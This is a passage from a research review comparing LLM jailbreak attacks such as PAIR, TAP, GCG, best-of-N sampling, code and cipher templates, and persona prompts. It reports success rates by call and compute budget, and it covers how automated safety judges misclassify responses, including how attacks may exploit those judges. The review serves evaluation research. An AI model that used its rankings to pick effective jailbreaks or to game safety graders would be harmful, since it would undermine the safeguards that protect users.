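*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes the assumption that the exponent α is constant. In a model fitted to data from five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, α drifts as the number of tries grows, so a prediction far beyond the measured range may be wrong. Biroli also limits the theory to attacks that draw every new prompt in the same way, independently of earlier ones. This excludes PAIR, AutoDAN and GCG, in which each new prompt depends on what happened before.

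That dependence can raise or lower the success rate. In the JailbreakBench test by He and colleagues, PAIR succeeded on 0.8% of requests on the first call and 29.8% within five calls. Five independent tries, each with a 0.8% chance, would have succeeded on about 4%. Feedback may explain the jump, or the first prompt may have been unusually weak. PAIR's success rate later rose more slowly, by only 6.6 percentage points between 50 and 100 calls.

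### Repeated sampling as an attack

Best-of-N jailbreaking sends a request repeatedly, making small random changes to its characters while keeping it readable. It uses no feedback and no second model. Hughes and colleagues tried it on 159 HarmBench requests, and people checked every response that the judge flagged. Against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sending each request once without changes succeeded 0.6% of the time. Best-of-N succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. Against GPT-4o, it succeeded on 89% within 10,000 tries.

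The changes to the prompts mattered, because with the target models' randomness on, 500 altered prompts succeeded on at least 3.5 times as many requests as 500 copies of the plain one. But when the researchers sent successful text prompts again, they produced a harmful response only about 30% of the time. The attack mostly finds lucky combinations of prompt and response, so a successful prompt is much less reusable than a good persona would be.

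Some requests were also consistently harder than others. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries each one took, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. This is direct evidence against giving every request the same *p*.

Combining a fixed text with repeated sampling can make both more effective. Hughes and colleagues tested a long fixed opening that, on its own, succeeded on 6.3% of requests against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Adding it to every altered prompt cut the number of tries needed to reach a 74% success rate from 6,000 to 274. Testing a persona once may therefore be a poor guide to how well it would work over many varied attempts.

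Some of the gain from extra tries can also come from judging error. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated unchanged requests 100 times, a judge that checked only for refusal phrases counted every request as a success.

### Eleven attacks with the same call limit

He and colleagues gave eleven attacks up to 100 target calls on each of 200 HarmBench requests. The targets were two Llama 3.1 models, OpenAI's two open gpt-oss models and GPT-4o, all with randomness turned off. Llama Guard 4 judged the responses. Qwen2.5-7B was the attacker model for every attack that needed one. An attack stopped at its first success, and refused or blocked calls counted toward its limit. Each fixed template got one call.

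| Attack | How it gets its prompts | Most calls | Average ASR | Range across the five targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | A model rewrites the request, which then goes into a structured scenario | 100 | 98.7% | 97–99.5% |
| CodeAttack | Eight programming templates | 8 | 90.7% | 83.5–96% |
| CipherChat | Five encodings | 5 | 88.5% | 76.5–96% |
| Repeated sampling | Random character changes | 100 | 81.3% | 54.5–96% |
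| TAP | Branching rewrites by a model | 100 | 70.3% | 22.5–94.5% |
| Rainbow Teaming | A model builds an archive of varied prompts | 100 | 65.9% | 0–98% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | A model draws on a library of strategies | 100 | 61.7% | 16–92% |
| PAIR | Rewriting by a model | 100 | 60.8% | 30.5–79.5% |
| GPTFuzz | A model mutates human-written templates | 100 | 43.7% | 15–82.5% |
| AutoDAN, black-box version | Genetic search with an attacker model | 100 | 27.7% | 11–37.5% |
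| DeepInception | Eight fictional scenarios | 8 | 24.1% | 0–56.5% |

These results support the conclusion that algorithmic complexity is a poor guide to success. CodeAttack and repeated sampling use no attacker model, yet both beat six of the seven attacks that use one. CodeAttack also needed very few calls. Against the smaller Llama model, one of its templates succeeded on 62% of requests at the first call, and neither PAIR nor repeated sampling matched that rate in its first ten calls.

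However, the results do not support persona prompts. CodeAttack, CipherChat and repeated sampling all change the form of the request without giving the model a part to play. DeepInception, the template attack closest to role-play, came last on average and trailed PAIR on all five targets. He and colleagues did not test DAN or AIM as fixed prompts. Anyone citing this study as evidence that "simple prompts" match search should add that those prompts were mostly code and ciphers.

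ReNeLLM is hard to classify. It uses an attacker model to rewrite the request, which makes it more elaborate than a template, but it also relies on ready-made scenarios. Its near-perfect score suggests that the two approaches work well together.

The AutoDAN score is for the black-box version, not the original method. The seven attacks that use an attacker model may all do better with a stronger one, as Panfilov and colleagues found for PAIR and TAP. Switching the attacker to Mistral, another 7B model, raised PAIR's average on JailbreakBench from 54.4% to 62.6%, still well below the 78.6% for repeated sampling.

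The set-up worked against repeated sampling because He and colleagues turned off randomness in every target model. Hughes and colleagues had found that doing this lowered repeated sampling's success rate by 0.7 to 27.7 percentage points, depending on the model.

### How the order changes with the limit

A limit of 100 calls is only one possible choice. On the smaller Llama model, TAP led repeated sampling by 60.5% to 43.5% after five calls. After 100 calls, repeated sampling led by 96.0% to 91.5%. He and colleagues also report averages over the five targets at several limits, using the 100 JailbreakBench requests:

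| Attack | 1 call | 5 calls | 10 calls | 30 calls | 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 40.4% | 83.8% | 92.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% |
| TAP | 16.4% | 36.4% | 45.2% | 59.6% | 71.6% |
| Repeated sampling | 9.2% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 59.6% | 78.6% |
| Rainbow Teaming | 2.2% | 24.4% | 33.4% | 55.0% | 77.2% |
| PAIR | 0.8% | 29.8% | 36.8% | 43.0% | 54.4% |
| AutoDAN, black-box version | 2.0% | 10.0% | 14.0% | 33.8% | 44.2% |

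PAIR ranked last of the eight attacks at one call, third at five and sixth at 100. TAP did better than repeated sampling at low call limits, matched it at 30 calls and did worse at higher limits. If a provider blocks an account after a few suspicious prompts, TAP is more dangerous than repeated sampling. An attacker with many accounts and plenty of time would do better with repeated sampling, which is also much easier to run.

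The table also allows a comparison between PAIR and fiction at similar numbers of calls. DeepInception's eight templates succeeded on 31.4% of the JailbreakBench requests on average, while PAIR had reached 29.8% after five calls and 36.8% after ten. The two were therefore nearly equal after about the same number of calls, and PAIR gained most of its final lead in the additional calls it made.

Attacks with the same limit can therefore make different numbers of calls. DeepInception stopped at eight because it had run out of templates. More scenarios, or random variations on the same ones, might have raised its success rate on GPT-4o, where it had already reached 65%. Either change looks less promising on the larger Llama model, where all eight scenarios together succeeded on only 4% of requests.

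Small gaps in these tables may be due to chance. He and colleagues resampled the requests 2,000 times for two of the targets. The curves kept their general shape, but some attacks' confidence intervals overlapped at particular limits. Those intervals account only for the choice of requests, not for variation from rerunning an attack or any errors by the judge.

### Twenty calls against newer models

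He and colleagues ran a smaller test that included GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and allowed up to 20 calls to the target model for each JailbreakBench request. GPT-4o scored the responses on a strict rubric, and only the top score counted as a success.

| Attack | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 50% | 12% | 43% | 35.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 31% | 54% | 21% | 35.3% |
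| CodeAttack | 33% | 11% | 11% | 18.3% |
| Repeated sampling | 7% | 2% | 12% | 7.0% |

TAP beat both simple attacks on all three models, though it led CodeAttack by only one request in 100 on Gemini. This is the best evidence from equal-call tests that search has an advantage on more recent models. But in the same test, CodeAttack beat TAP on the gpt-oss models, by 86% to 60% on the smaller one and 76% to 31% on the larger, so the ranking depends on how each model responds to requests disguised as code.

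CodeAttack again stopped after eight calls. On the three newer models, TAP averaged 12.7% at five calls and 20.3% at ten, so its result at a similar number of calls was close to CodeAttack's 18.3%. TAP's clear lead came from later calls. This is an advantage for an attacker, because TAP can keep producing new prompts after a short list of templates has run out, but it does not show that an individual TAP prompt was better than a CodeAttack template.

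Repeated sampling was an especially poor choice against these models for an attacker limited to 20 calls. Its 7% success rate might rise considerably with 100 or 1,000 calls.

The test included neither PAIR nor any persona or fictional-scenario template, so it doesn't show how role-play would have done on GPT-5, Gemini or Claude. He and colleagues also tested their own attack, which combines rewriting with low-effort changes to the prompt's form and had the highest average.

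The limit on target calls does not cover attacker calls. TAP made about 47 attacker calls per request on the three newer models. ReNeLLM can also reject and rewrite its own prompts before sending one. Against the smaller Llama model, ReNeLLM reached 60% with a single target call per request, after an average of 17.5 attacker calls. PAIR needed a limit of 13 target calls to reach the same level but averaged only about seven attacker calls. Which method is more efficient depends on whether target calls or attacker calls cost more.

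### Counting computation instead

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) measures effort by total floating-point operations. It also tests personas more directly, because its template attack includes AIM, a role-play frame and a "developer mode" prompt.

The template attack picks one of eight transformations at random at each step, with no feedback. The transformations include encodings and instructions about answer style. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared this attack with PAIR and GCG on nine open models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used 200 HarmBench requests, with ten steps per request and ten repetitions of each experiment. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model judged the responses.

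Running a model once takes about 2*NL* operations, where *N* is its number of parameters and *L* is the number of tokens it processes. The cost of each step follows:

Template step = 2*N*(target) × *L*(response) + 2*N*(judge) × *L*(judge)

PAIR step = template step + 2*N*(attacker) × *L*(attacker)

GCG step = template step + (128 + 3) × 2*N*(target) × *L*(search)

PAIR adds the attacker model's computation. GCG adds the computation needed to test 128 candidate suffixes on the target and calculate gradients, which is counted as three more runs. For a 7-billion-parameter target and a search text of 100 tokens, GCG's addition is about 183 trillion operations, compared with 3.5 trillion for the same target to write a 250-token response.

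The team then drew a risk-compute curve for each attack and model. For each limit of up to ten steps, the curve shows the average computation used so far and the share of requests on which the attack had succeeded. Computation stops accumulating for a request once the attack succeeds on it. One summary figure is the average computation needed to succeed on half the requests, given here in trillions of operations:

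| Target | ASR in ten steps: templates / PAIR / GCG | Computation to reach 50%: templates / PAIR / GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 99% / 99% / 99% | 8 / 16 / 20 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 98% / 97% / 81% | 13 / 34 / 174 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 94% / 97% / 73% | 23 / 39 / 400 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 86% / 98% / 36% | 21 / 31 / not reached |
| Tulu 3, 8 billion, final version | 90% / 79% / 54% | 26 / 72 / 504 |

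Templates and PAIR both call the target once per step, so the ASR columns also compare them at an equal number of calls. The templates had the higher ASR on four of the nine models, PAIR on three, and they tied on two. On every model, the templates needed less computation than PAIR to reach 50% ASR.

This is the strongest equal-effort result for simple prompts that include personas. It does not show that the personas caused the success, because the paper does not report success rates for individual templates. In its one worked example of the template attack, AIM and the developer-mode prompt both failed. The prompt that worked was an instruction about the answer's format. The same instruction had failed eight steps earlier, so repetition was part of the reason it worked.

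PAIR's rates may also be too high. The judge received the rewritten prompt and the response but not the original request, so it could not check whether the meaning had changed. In the paper's example, PAIR began with a request about pirating files and ended with a question about sharing open-source software, which is legal, but the judge still counted the response as a success. On the other hand, PAIR ran as a single chain with a 7B attacker model and sent the plain request at its first step, which could have lowered its rates.

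Between the smallest and largest Qwen2.5 models, the computation GCG needed to reach 50% rose about twentyfold, compared with 2.8 times for templates and 2.5 times for PAIR. Much of GCG's rise comes from running a larger model. The largest has 14 times as many parameters as the smallest, so testing each suffix takes 14 times the computation even if the model is no harder to jailbreak. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance, but it comes from runs of only ten steps, and GCG normally runs for 500.

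The order of the three attacks is more trustworthy than their exact totals or the ratios between them. Under the cost formula, an 8-billion-parameter judge that reads 1,800 tokens, the low end of the paper's range, uses about 29 trillion operations on a single response. The paper reports lower totals for entire template attacks, so those totals must be based on a different count of the judge's work.

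Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, also put attacks on a common scale of floating-point operations. They compared four types: optimisation, self-refinement prompting, sampling and selection, and genetic search. To each they fitted a saturating exponential, a curve that rises quickly and then levels off. Such a curve can be written as

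success = *a* × (1 − e^(−*bC*))

where *C* is the computation used, *a* is the ceiling and *b* sets how quickly the attack approaches it. An attack with *a* = 0.5 and *b* = 1 beats one with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.2 by 32% to 16% at *C* = 1, but loses by 50% to 78% at *C* = 10. A single success rate cannot show whether an attack is fast or has a high ceiling.

Wang and colleagues found that prompting methods generally used computation more efficiently than optimisation. When they compared the two kinds of update from the same starting point, the prompting method made more progress. "Prompting" here includes attacks in which a model refines its own prompts, as in PAIR, so the finding is that one kind of search is generally more efficient than another. This is consistent with Ehghaghi and colleagues' conclusion that searching token by token takes a lot of computation, but it is not evidence that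 a fixed persona prompt can match PAIR.

The two families of curves also predict different success rates for attackers who make thousands of tries. Under the formula of Feng and colleagues, success keeps rising slowly toward 100% as tries accumulate. A saturating curve can level off well below that, as DeepInception's must once it has used all its templates. Both curves may still fit data from small budgets well.

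### A penalty for each extra step

Menon and Cheng (2026), in *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, keep the ordinary success rate but take points away from successes that needed many steps. Each request receives the score

Z = max(0, S − 0.2 × (*k* ÷ *N*)²)

where S is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, *k* is the number of extra steps and *N* is the most the attack could have used. An immediate success scores 1, a success that used every step scores 0.8, and a failure scores 0. The reasoning is that every extra call gives a provider another chance to notice the attack.

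They compared GCG and PAIR with a version of PAP that sends one persuasive rewrite of the request. In each cell with an arrow, the first figure is the ordinary ASR and the second includes the penalty.

| Target | GCG, 250 steps | PAIR, 20 steps | PAP, one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 54% → 45% | 17% → 14% | 16% |
| Mistral-7B | 46% → 39% | 31% → 25% | 25% |
| Zephyr-7B | 53% → 45% | 60% → 48% | 61% |

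Even without a penalty, one persuasive prompt did about as well as 20 rounds of PAIR on Vicuna and Zephyr, and six points worse on Mistral. With about 100 requests per model, a six-point gap could be due to chance. The result supports the case for simple framing, although PAP needs another model to write the prompt. PAIR's 17% on Vicuna is far below what other studies found, so the set-up may not have suited PAIR. Menon and Cheng did not check their judge against human labels.

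The penalty adds little to the comparison. PAIR lost exactly a fifth of its score on every model because it always ran all 20 rounds, so each success received the maximum penalty. The formula also divides by each attack's own limit, so a PAIR success after 20 calls loses more than a GCG success halfway through 250 steps. Dividing by one shared limit would fix this, but the weight of 0.2 would still be a matter of judgement, and a much larger weight could change which attack comes first.

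### Which attacks each measure favours

Counting calls to the target favours attacks that do their work elsewhere, such as ReNeLLM. It also favours fixed templates, because the calls that went into writing them aren't counted. Repeated sampling looks worse on this measure because it searches only on the target. The measure suits attackers whose main worry is a rate limit or a suspended account.

Counting computation favours templates and repeated sampling, which need no second model. It heavily penalises GCG, and PAIR when the attacker model is large. *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) notes that a list of ready-made jailbreaks would count as using no computation, and that AutoDAN's total leaves out the effort behind its starting prompt. Counting computation therefore misses the human work in both cases.

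| Measure | What it leaves out | Attacks that look better |
|---|---|---|
| Target calls | Attacker-model calls, human preparation | ReNeLLM, TAP, CodeAttack |
| Computation | Human preparation, risk of detection | Fixed templates, repeated sampling |
| Human labour | Calls and computation | Repeated sampling, GCG, PAIR |

None of these studies measured human labour. Including it would favour repeated sampling most, since that method needs only a short program, and would most disadvantage personas that people revised over months. But the work of developing a persona is spread over every request it is used for. Suppose someone makes 500 target calls testing a persona before it works. If it is then used for ten requests, the average is 51 calls per request, about the same as PAIR's estimated 58 on GPT-4. If it is used for 1,000, the average is 1.5. Someone who copies the persona from a website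 needs only one call per request, until a model update stops it working and somebody has to write another.

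## Whether graders create or hide the difference

Even when two attacks get the same number of calls, the comparison can be unfair, because the judge may misclassify responses to one of them more often. In their main test, He and colleagues used a safety classifier, and in the smaller one they used a model with a strict rubric, so the results in their two tables reflect different standards. Judging errors can create or hide a gap between a search attack and a persona prompt, and in some comparisons changing the judge changes which attack has the higher success rate.

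### How each kind of judge goes wrong

The simplest judge checks for refusal phrases, such as an apology, and counts every response without one as a success. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) gives the example of a request for an advertisement persuading children to eat laundry detergent. The model responded with a warning to parents to keep detergent away from children. The warning contained none of the listed phrases, so the judge recorded a jailbreak. The judge can also miss a success when a response apologises first and then answers.

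Some early studies graded responses with moderation classifiers, which detect toxic or dangerous text. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, points out that a response can be toxic without answering the request, and that a harmful answer can be polite. A classifier trained to judge jailbreaks avoids this problem by evaluating the request and response together. The one released with HarmBench is Llama 2 13B fine-tuned for this task. Such a classifier can still fail on responses unlike most of its training data, such as stories or garbled text.

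A third option is a general language model with written instructions, often a rubric. Its verdict depends heavily on which model is used. Davis and colleagues gave the same instructions to three judge models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and the measured success rate of I-GCG, a descendant of GCG, ranged from 6% to 88%. A judge model can also accept a response that is on a related topic but doesn't answer the request. In one case, the request was for ways to mine cryptocurrency on other people's hacked devices, and the judge accepted an explanation of how to investigate a hacked wallet.

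Researchers check all these judges against people, who also disagree with each other. In one dataset that Mu used, three annotators reached an agreement score of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. Studies also define success differently. The annotators for *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) counted a response as harmful if the model was trying to comply, even if its instructions would fail in practice. The same response could count as a failed jailbreak under a standard based on usefulness to an attacker.

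### StrongREJECT and empty jailbreaks

In 2024, most automatic judges checked only whether the model had refused. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) showed how misleading this could be. An earlier paper had reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic succeeded against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly, Lu and colleagues tried to reproduce the result, the responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

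Their rubric asks a judge model whether the response is a refusal, how specific it is and how convincing it is:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) ÷ 2

Here *refused* is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the program rescales each rating to between 0 and 1. A willing response rated 4 for specificity and 2 for convincingness scores (0.75 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing response rated 1 on both.

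Souly and colleagues compared this rubric with older judges on 1,361 responses from 17 jailbreaks, using the median rating of five people as the reference. In the table, the average error is on a scale from 0 to 1, and a positive error means the judge rated responses as more successful than people did. The last column covers GPT-3.5 only and compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

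| Judge | Average error | Agreement with human ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| PAIR's rating instructions | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

The ranking column matters more here because a judge that overrated every attack equally would not change their order. Phrase matching tended to rank the jailbreaks that people rated lowest near the top, so a comparison based on it could be wrong about which attack works better, even with a large sample.

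The team then used the rubric to score 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1 70B. Most did poorly. PAIR and PAP, the persuasion attack, were among the few that did well, and both use a second model to write the prompt. These results were evidence by 2024 that automated rewriting kept its advantage when the judge assessed the content of the answer, although PAIR's score also reflects its repeated attempts.

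### Eight attacks under three judges

More recent results point the other way. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on Llama 2-7B, Vicuna-7B and Qwen3-8B, using 50 AdvBench requests chosen to avoid near-duplicates. They applied three judges:

- a list of refusal phrases;
- a classifier trained on pairs of responses, in which people had marked the more helpful or harmless one;
- Qwen3-30B with the StrongREJECT rubric, which counted a score above 0.5 as a success.

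When an attack produced several responses, the phrase rule counted it as a success if at least one had no refusal phrase, and the rubric judge used the highest score. The classifier graded the response that a separate model had picked as most promising. The table gives each attack's average over the three target models, or 150 combinations of request and model.

| Attack | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Rubric |
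|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into rarely used languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| PAIR | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Rewording | 88.0% | 15.3% | 22.7% |
| DeepInception | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| GCG | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| AutoDAN | 63.3% | 6.7% | 36.7% |
| PAP | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Example conversations placed before the request | 14.0% | 1.3% | 15.3% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

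PAIR has a higher success rate than DeepInception, the fictional scenario, under phrase matching (91% vs. 66%) and the classifier (46% vs. 0%), but a lower one under the rubric (21% vs. 37%). Whether search appears more successful than fiction therefore depends on the grader.

The reversal is stronger on some models than on others. Under the rubric, DeepInception led PAIR by 30% to 8% on Llama 2 and by 50% to 20% on Qwen3. On Vicuna, PAIR led by one request, 34% to 32%. PAIR could generate up to nine responses per request and DeepInception only one, so extra attempts cannot explain DeepInception's lead.

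PAIR's fall from 91% to 21% means that most of its apparent successes contained no refusal phrase but did not give a specific, convincing answer to the original request. The attacker model may have caused this by softening the request while rewriting it. DeepInception's zero is harder to interpret. The classifier may not recognise harmful content inside a story, or the rubric judge, which is instructed to choose the higher rating when unsure, may rate stories too highly. Only people reading the responses could settle this, and nobody labelled them.

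The team did look at the responses to the translation attack, which ranks first under two judges and last under the third. Of the 50 Vicuna responses that the scoring model picked, 31 only translated the request back into English, apparently because Vicuna took translation as its task. This is strong evidence that the 96% is wrong, and that a trained classifier can make some of the same mistakes as a list of phrases.

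In the other reversal that Nguyen and colleagues found, a new budget put DeepInception ahead of rewording on Vicuna. Both results used the rubric, so the reversal came from the attempts and how the search arranged them, not from the judge.

The judges again disagreed widely on the plain requests that the team sent 100 times each to Llama 2, using the default randomness setting of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. The success rate was 100% under phrase matching, 80% under the classifier and 50% under the rubric. Some of the responses were incoherent text containing words from the request. The informal reading by hand had given about 42%, so most of the gain from repetition was real under the rubric, but less than half was real under phrase matching.

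The study has several weaknesses as a test of the attacks themselves. The targets are small, two of them date from 2023, and the attacks had unequal budgets. The rubric judge, Qwen3-30B, also wrote PAP's prompts and scored PAIR's attempts during the search, so it was not independent. The team ran the full benchmark only once. The table is therefore much better evidence that the choice of judge can determine which attack scores highest than it is that fiction beats PAIR.

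### How accurate current judges are

Several studies in 2026 compared judges with human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, used 596 responses that three people had labelled to validate the HarmBench classifier. The accuracy figures imply the following rates:

| Judge | Responses judged successful | Failures wrongly accepted | Successes missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 45% | – | – |
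| HarmBench classifier | 53% | 16% | 3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini with a short rubric | 36% | 13% | 35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B with the same rubric | 8% | 1% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B with the same rubric | 3% | 1% | 94% |

The success rate for the same responses ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the grader. The three prompted models are small, and Gao did not tune the wording of their instructions, so the result is weak evidence about how larger judges would perform. The classifier also had an advantage because this dataset was made for it.

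Mu got much better results from a larger judge model with 27 billion parameters, modified not to refuse to read harmful text. Mu ran five published sets of judging instructions on this model and tested the HarmBench classifier separately. On 400 responses that included refusals, the best method was JADES, which breaks the request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It agreed with people 92.3% of the time, compared with 89.5% for the StrongREJECT rubric and 88.3% for the HarmBench classifier.

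Accuracy can make a judge look better than it is when most responses are failures. Mu's second dataset has 330 responses without explicit refusals, and people marked 73 as successes, so a judge that rejected everything would be right 78% of the time. The JailbreakBench instructions scored 85.5%, but their other figures imply that they wrongly accepted 30 of the 257 failures, or about 12%. JADES wrongly accepted 3.9%. The teams that built the two datasets also built JADES and another of the judges, so the datasets may favour methods that share those teams' idea of success.

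*A Coin Flip for Safety* found automated judges far less reliable. Its researchers collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under direct requests, GCG, a variant of GCG, PAIR and best-of-N sampling. They then tested four judges, including the HarmBench classifier and Llama Guard 3, on a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The judges' accuracy was close to 50%, no better than chance. On direct requests to Llama 3.1 8B, for example, the HarmBench classifier was right 45% of the time.

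This result probably differs from Mu's mainly because of how the responses were chosen. People labelled only responses that an automatic StrongREJECT judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the plain refusals that are easy to judge and left the hard cases. By the paper's counts, only 1,437 of the flagged responses (22%) were harmful, although its text swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless responses. *A Coin Flip for Safety* therefore shows that judges do badly on responses that one of them has already flagged as harmful, but not that they are right only half the time in an ordinary experiment.

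For recent frontier models, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its three automatic evaluators against 600 labelled responses. Used together, the evaluators agreed with people 89.0% of the time. They counted 2.3% of failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of successful ones. They missed 33% of successful jailbreaks in biology but 11.4% in cybersecurity.

A judge's error rate on one sample is a poor predictor of its error rate on another. In *MultiBreak* (2026), a study of multi-turn jailbreaks, Llama Guard marked many harmless answers as unsafe, although the PAIR team had chosen it because it rarely did so on their own examples. The StrongREJECT rubric's accuracy also varies. Souly and colleagues found that it gave responses that people considered harmless an average score of only 0.04, but with the small judge models that Davis and colleagues used, it was off by about 0.30 on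 refusals.

Davis and colleagues propose a different procedure that makes the verdict depend less on the judge model. A model infers the request from the response alone, and another call generates five similar requests as decoys. The response counts as a success if the inferred request matches the original better than most of the decoys do. For I-GCG, this cut the spread between judge models from 82 percentage points to 12. The method trades some sensitivity for fewer false successes, because it misses successful jailbreaks whose answers are too incomplete to reveal the request.

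A judge can make many errors and still rank attacks correctly if the errors fall about equally on all of them. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026), a study of jailbreaks that use pictures, tested this with a judge that agreed with a person on only 80% of 250 samples. Replacing the judge's verdicts with the person's would have shifted the four conditions' success rates by between −3.4 and +7.2 percentage points without changing their order. Comparisons of search with personas rarely include such a check. The responses they compare differ in ways that are likely to affect the judge, since a persona tends to produce theatrical text and PAIR may produce a sober answer to a milder question.

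### How extra attempts multiply judging errors

Repeated attempts also give a judge more chances to be wrong. If the judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of failed responses and its errors are independent, *K* failed attempts produce at least one false success with probability 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ, the same formula as for real successes. With *f* = 2%, this probability is 2% after one attempt. After 100 attempts, an attack that never produced a harmful answer would have an ASR of about 87% (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰).

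| Failures wrongly accepted | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 20 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 0.2% | 1% | 4% | 18% |
| 2% | 2% | 10% | 33% | 87% |
| 10% | 10% | 41% | 88% | Almost 100% |

The other kind of error, missing a real success, matters less as attempts accumulate. If a judge misses 23.6% of real successes, as in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a persona that works once has a 23.6% chance of getting no credit, while an attack that produces three real successes on the same request has only a 1.3% chance (0.236³). Both kinds of error therefore favour search and repeated sampling over a prompt sent once.

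False negatives and false positives can together reverse a ranking. At the leaderboard's error rates, a persona that truly succeeds on 40% of requests in one attempt has an expected ASR of 32% (0.764 × 0.40 + 0.023 × 0.60). A search that makes 20 attempts per request and never succeeds has an expected ASR of 37% (1 − 0.977²⁰), so it would appear to be the better attack.

Real errors are not independent, so these figures are closer to a worst case. A judge that correctly rejects a plain refusal once will usually reject it every time. Llama Guard, the judge in the original PAIR results, wrongly accepted 7% of failures in the validation sample. If those errors were independent, 90 attempts would produce a false success on nearly every request. But PAIR scored 0% on Claude-2, so the judge accepted none of up to 9,000 responses. Repeated attempts are most likely to produce a false success when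 the target gives varied, evasive or garbled responses, as models often do at high randomness settings.

Best-of-N sampling is the attack most exposed to this problem, because it can make thousands of attempts. In one example, *A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplied each attack's ASR by the judge's precision, the share of accepted responses that people also considered harmful. Best-of-N went from the highest ASR of the attacks compared to the lowest. This correction may be too large, because when a judge accepts ten responses to the same request, the chance that at least one is harmful is higher than the precision for a single response.

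At least some of the large gains from sampling are real, since people checked every response flagged as successful in the best-of-N tests by Hughes and colleagues. This checking is practical because it covers only the flagged responses, so it removes false successes but does not find successes the grader missed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends a safeguard that takes less work, which is to collect several accepted responses per request before calling the attack a success.

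### When the judge is part of the search

Search attacks often use a judge to decide when to stop. If the judge mistakes a harmless response for a harmful one, the search ends and records a success. Continuing might have produced a harmful response, so the mistake can raise the reported success rate while lowering the true one. To limit such mistakes, the original GPT-4 judges in PAIR and TAP count a response as a success only if it gets the highest possible rating, according to the appendix of *TRAP* (2026). This stricter rule reduces false stops but requires more model calls.

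The judge can also steer the search. An automated attack that keeps whatever scores well may find responses that the judge rates highly but that don't help an attacker. A fixed persona prompt doesn't change in response to the judge's scores, although its designers may have used the same kind of judge to choose it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* tested a version of GCG that uses a judge's verdicts to choose its next suffix. On Llama 3.1 8B, a different judge, JailJudge, was worse at separating harmful from harmless responses to this attack than to ordinary GCG. The chance that it scored a random harmful response above a random harmless one was 48%, compared with 64% for ordinary GCG. This would be expected if the attack had learned to produce responses that confuse judges. However, neither judge scores nor human ratings rose consistently during the attacks. Successful exploitation of the judge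 should have raised its scores, so the evidence for exploitation is suggestive at best.

PAIR may be less prone to exploiting a judge's quirks, since the quality of the judge inside the search barely changed PAIR's success rate in tests by Panfilov and colleagues. Its attacker writes fresh text after only a few rounds of feedback, which leaves little time to learn those quirks. The search may still stop too early if the judge wrongly marks a response as a success.

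Using the same judge to guide the attack and score the outcome, as *ATTCK-R* (2026) does, also makes the error hard to estimate. On 279 conversations labelled by two doctoral students in cybersecurity, that judge wrongly accepted about 12% of failures and missed about 15% of successes. *ATTCK-R* estimates the resulting error in the ASR at roughly 2.5 percentage points. With one verdict per request, the two errors cancel that closely only if the true success rate is between about 35% and 54%. At a true rate of 10%, the expected ASR would be 19% (0.85 × 0.10 + 0.12 × 0.90). The search could not have adapted to a separate final judge, although that judge would still make ordinary errors.

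### Whether a jailbreak damages the answer

An accurate judge may rate an attack poorly because the attack makes the model worse at the task. Souly and colleagues proposed this explanation for empty jailbreaks and tested it in two ways. They applied the 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without refusal training, so any change in its scores had to come from the quality of its answers. They also gave GPT-4o harmless exam questions with the jailbreaks applied. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to reduce performance the most.

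Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, gave the loss a name and a formula. They needed questions with checkable answers, so they trained or instructed models to refuse ordinary mathematics and biology questions, then jailbroke them. The tax compares accuracy among the responses that were not refusals with the accuracy of the original model:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy when jailbroken) ÷ original accuracy

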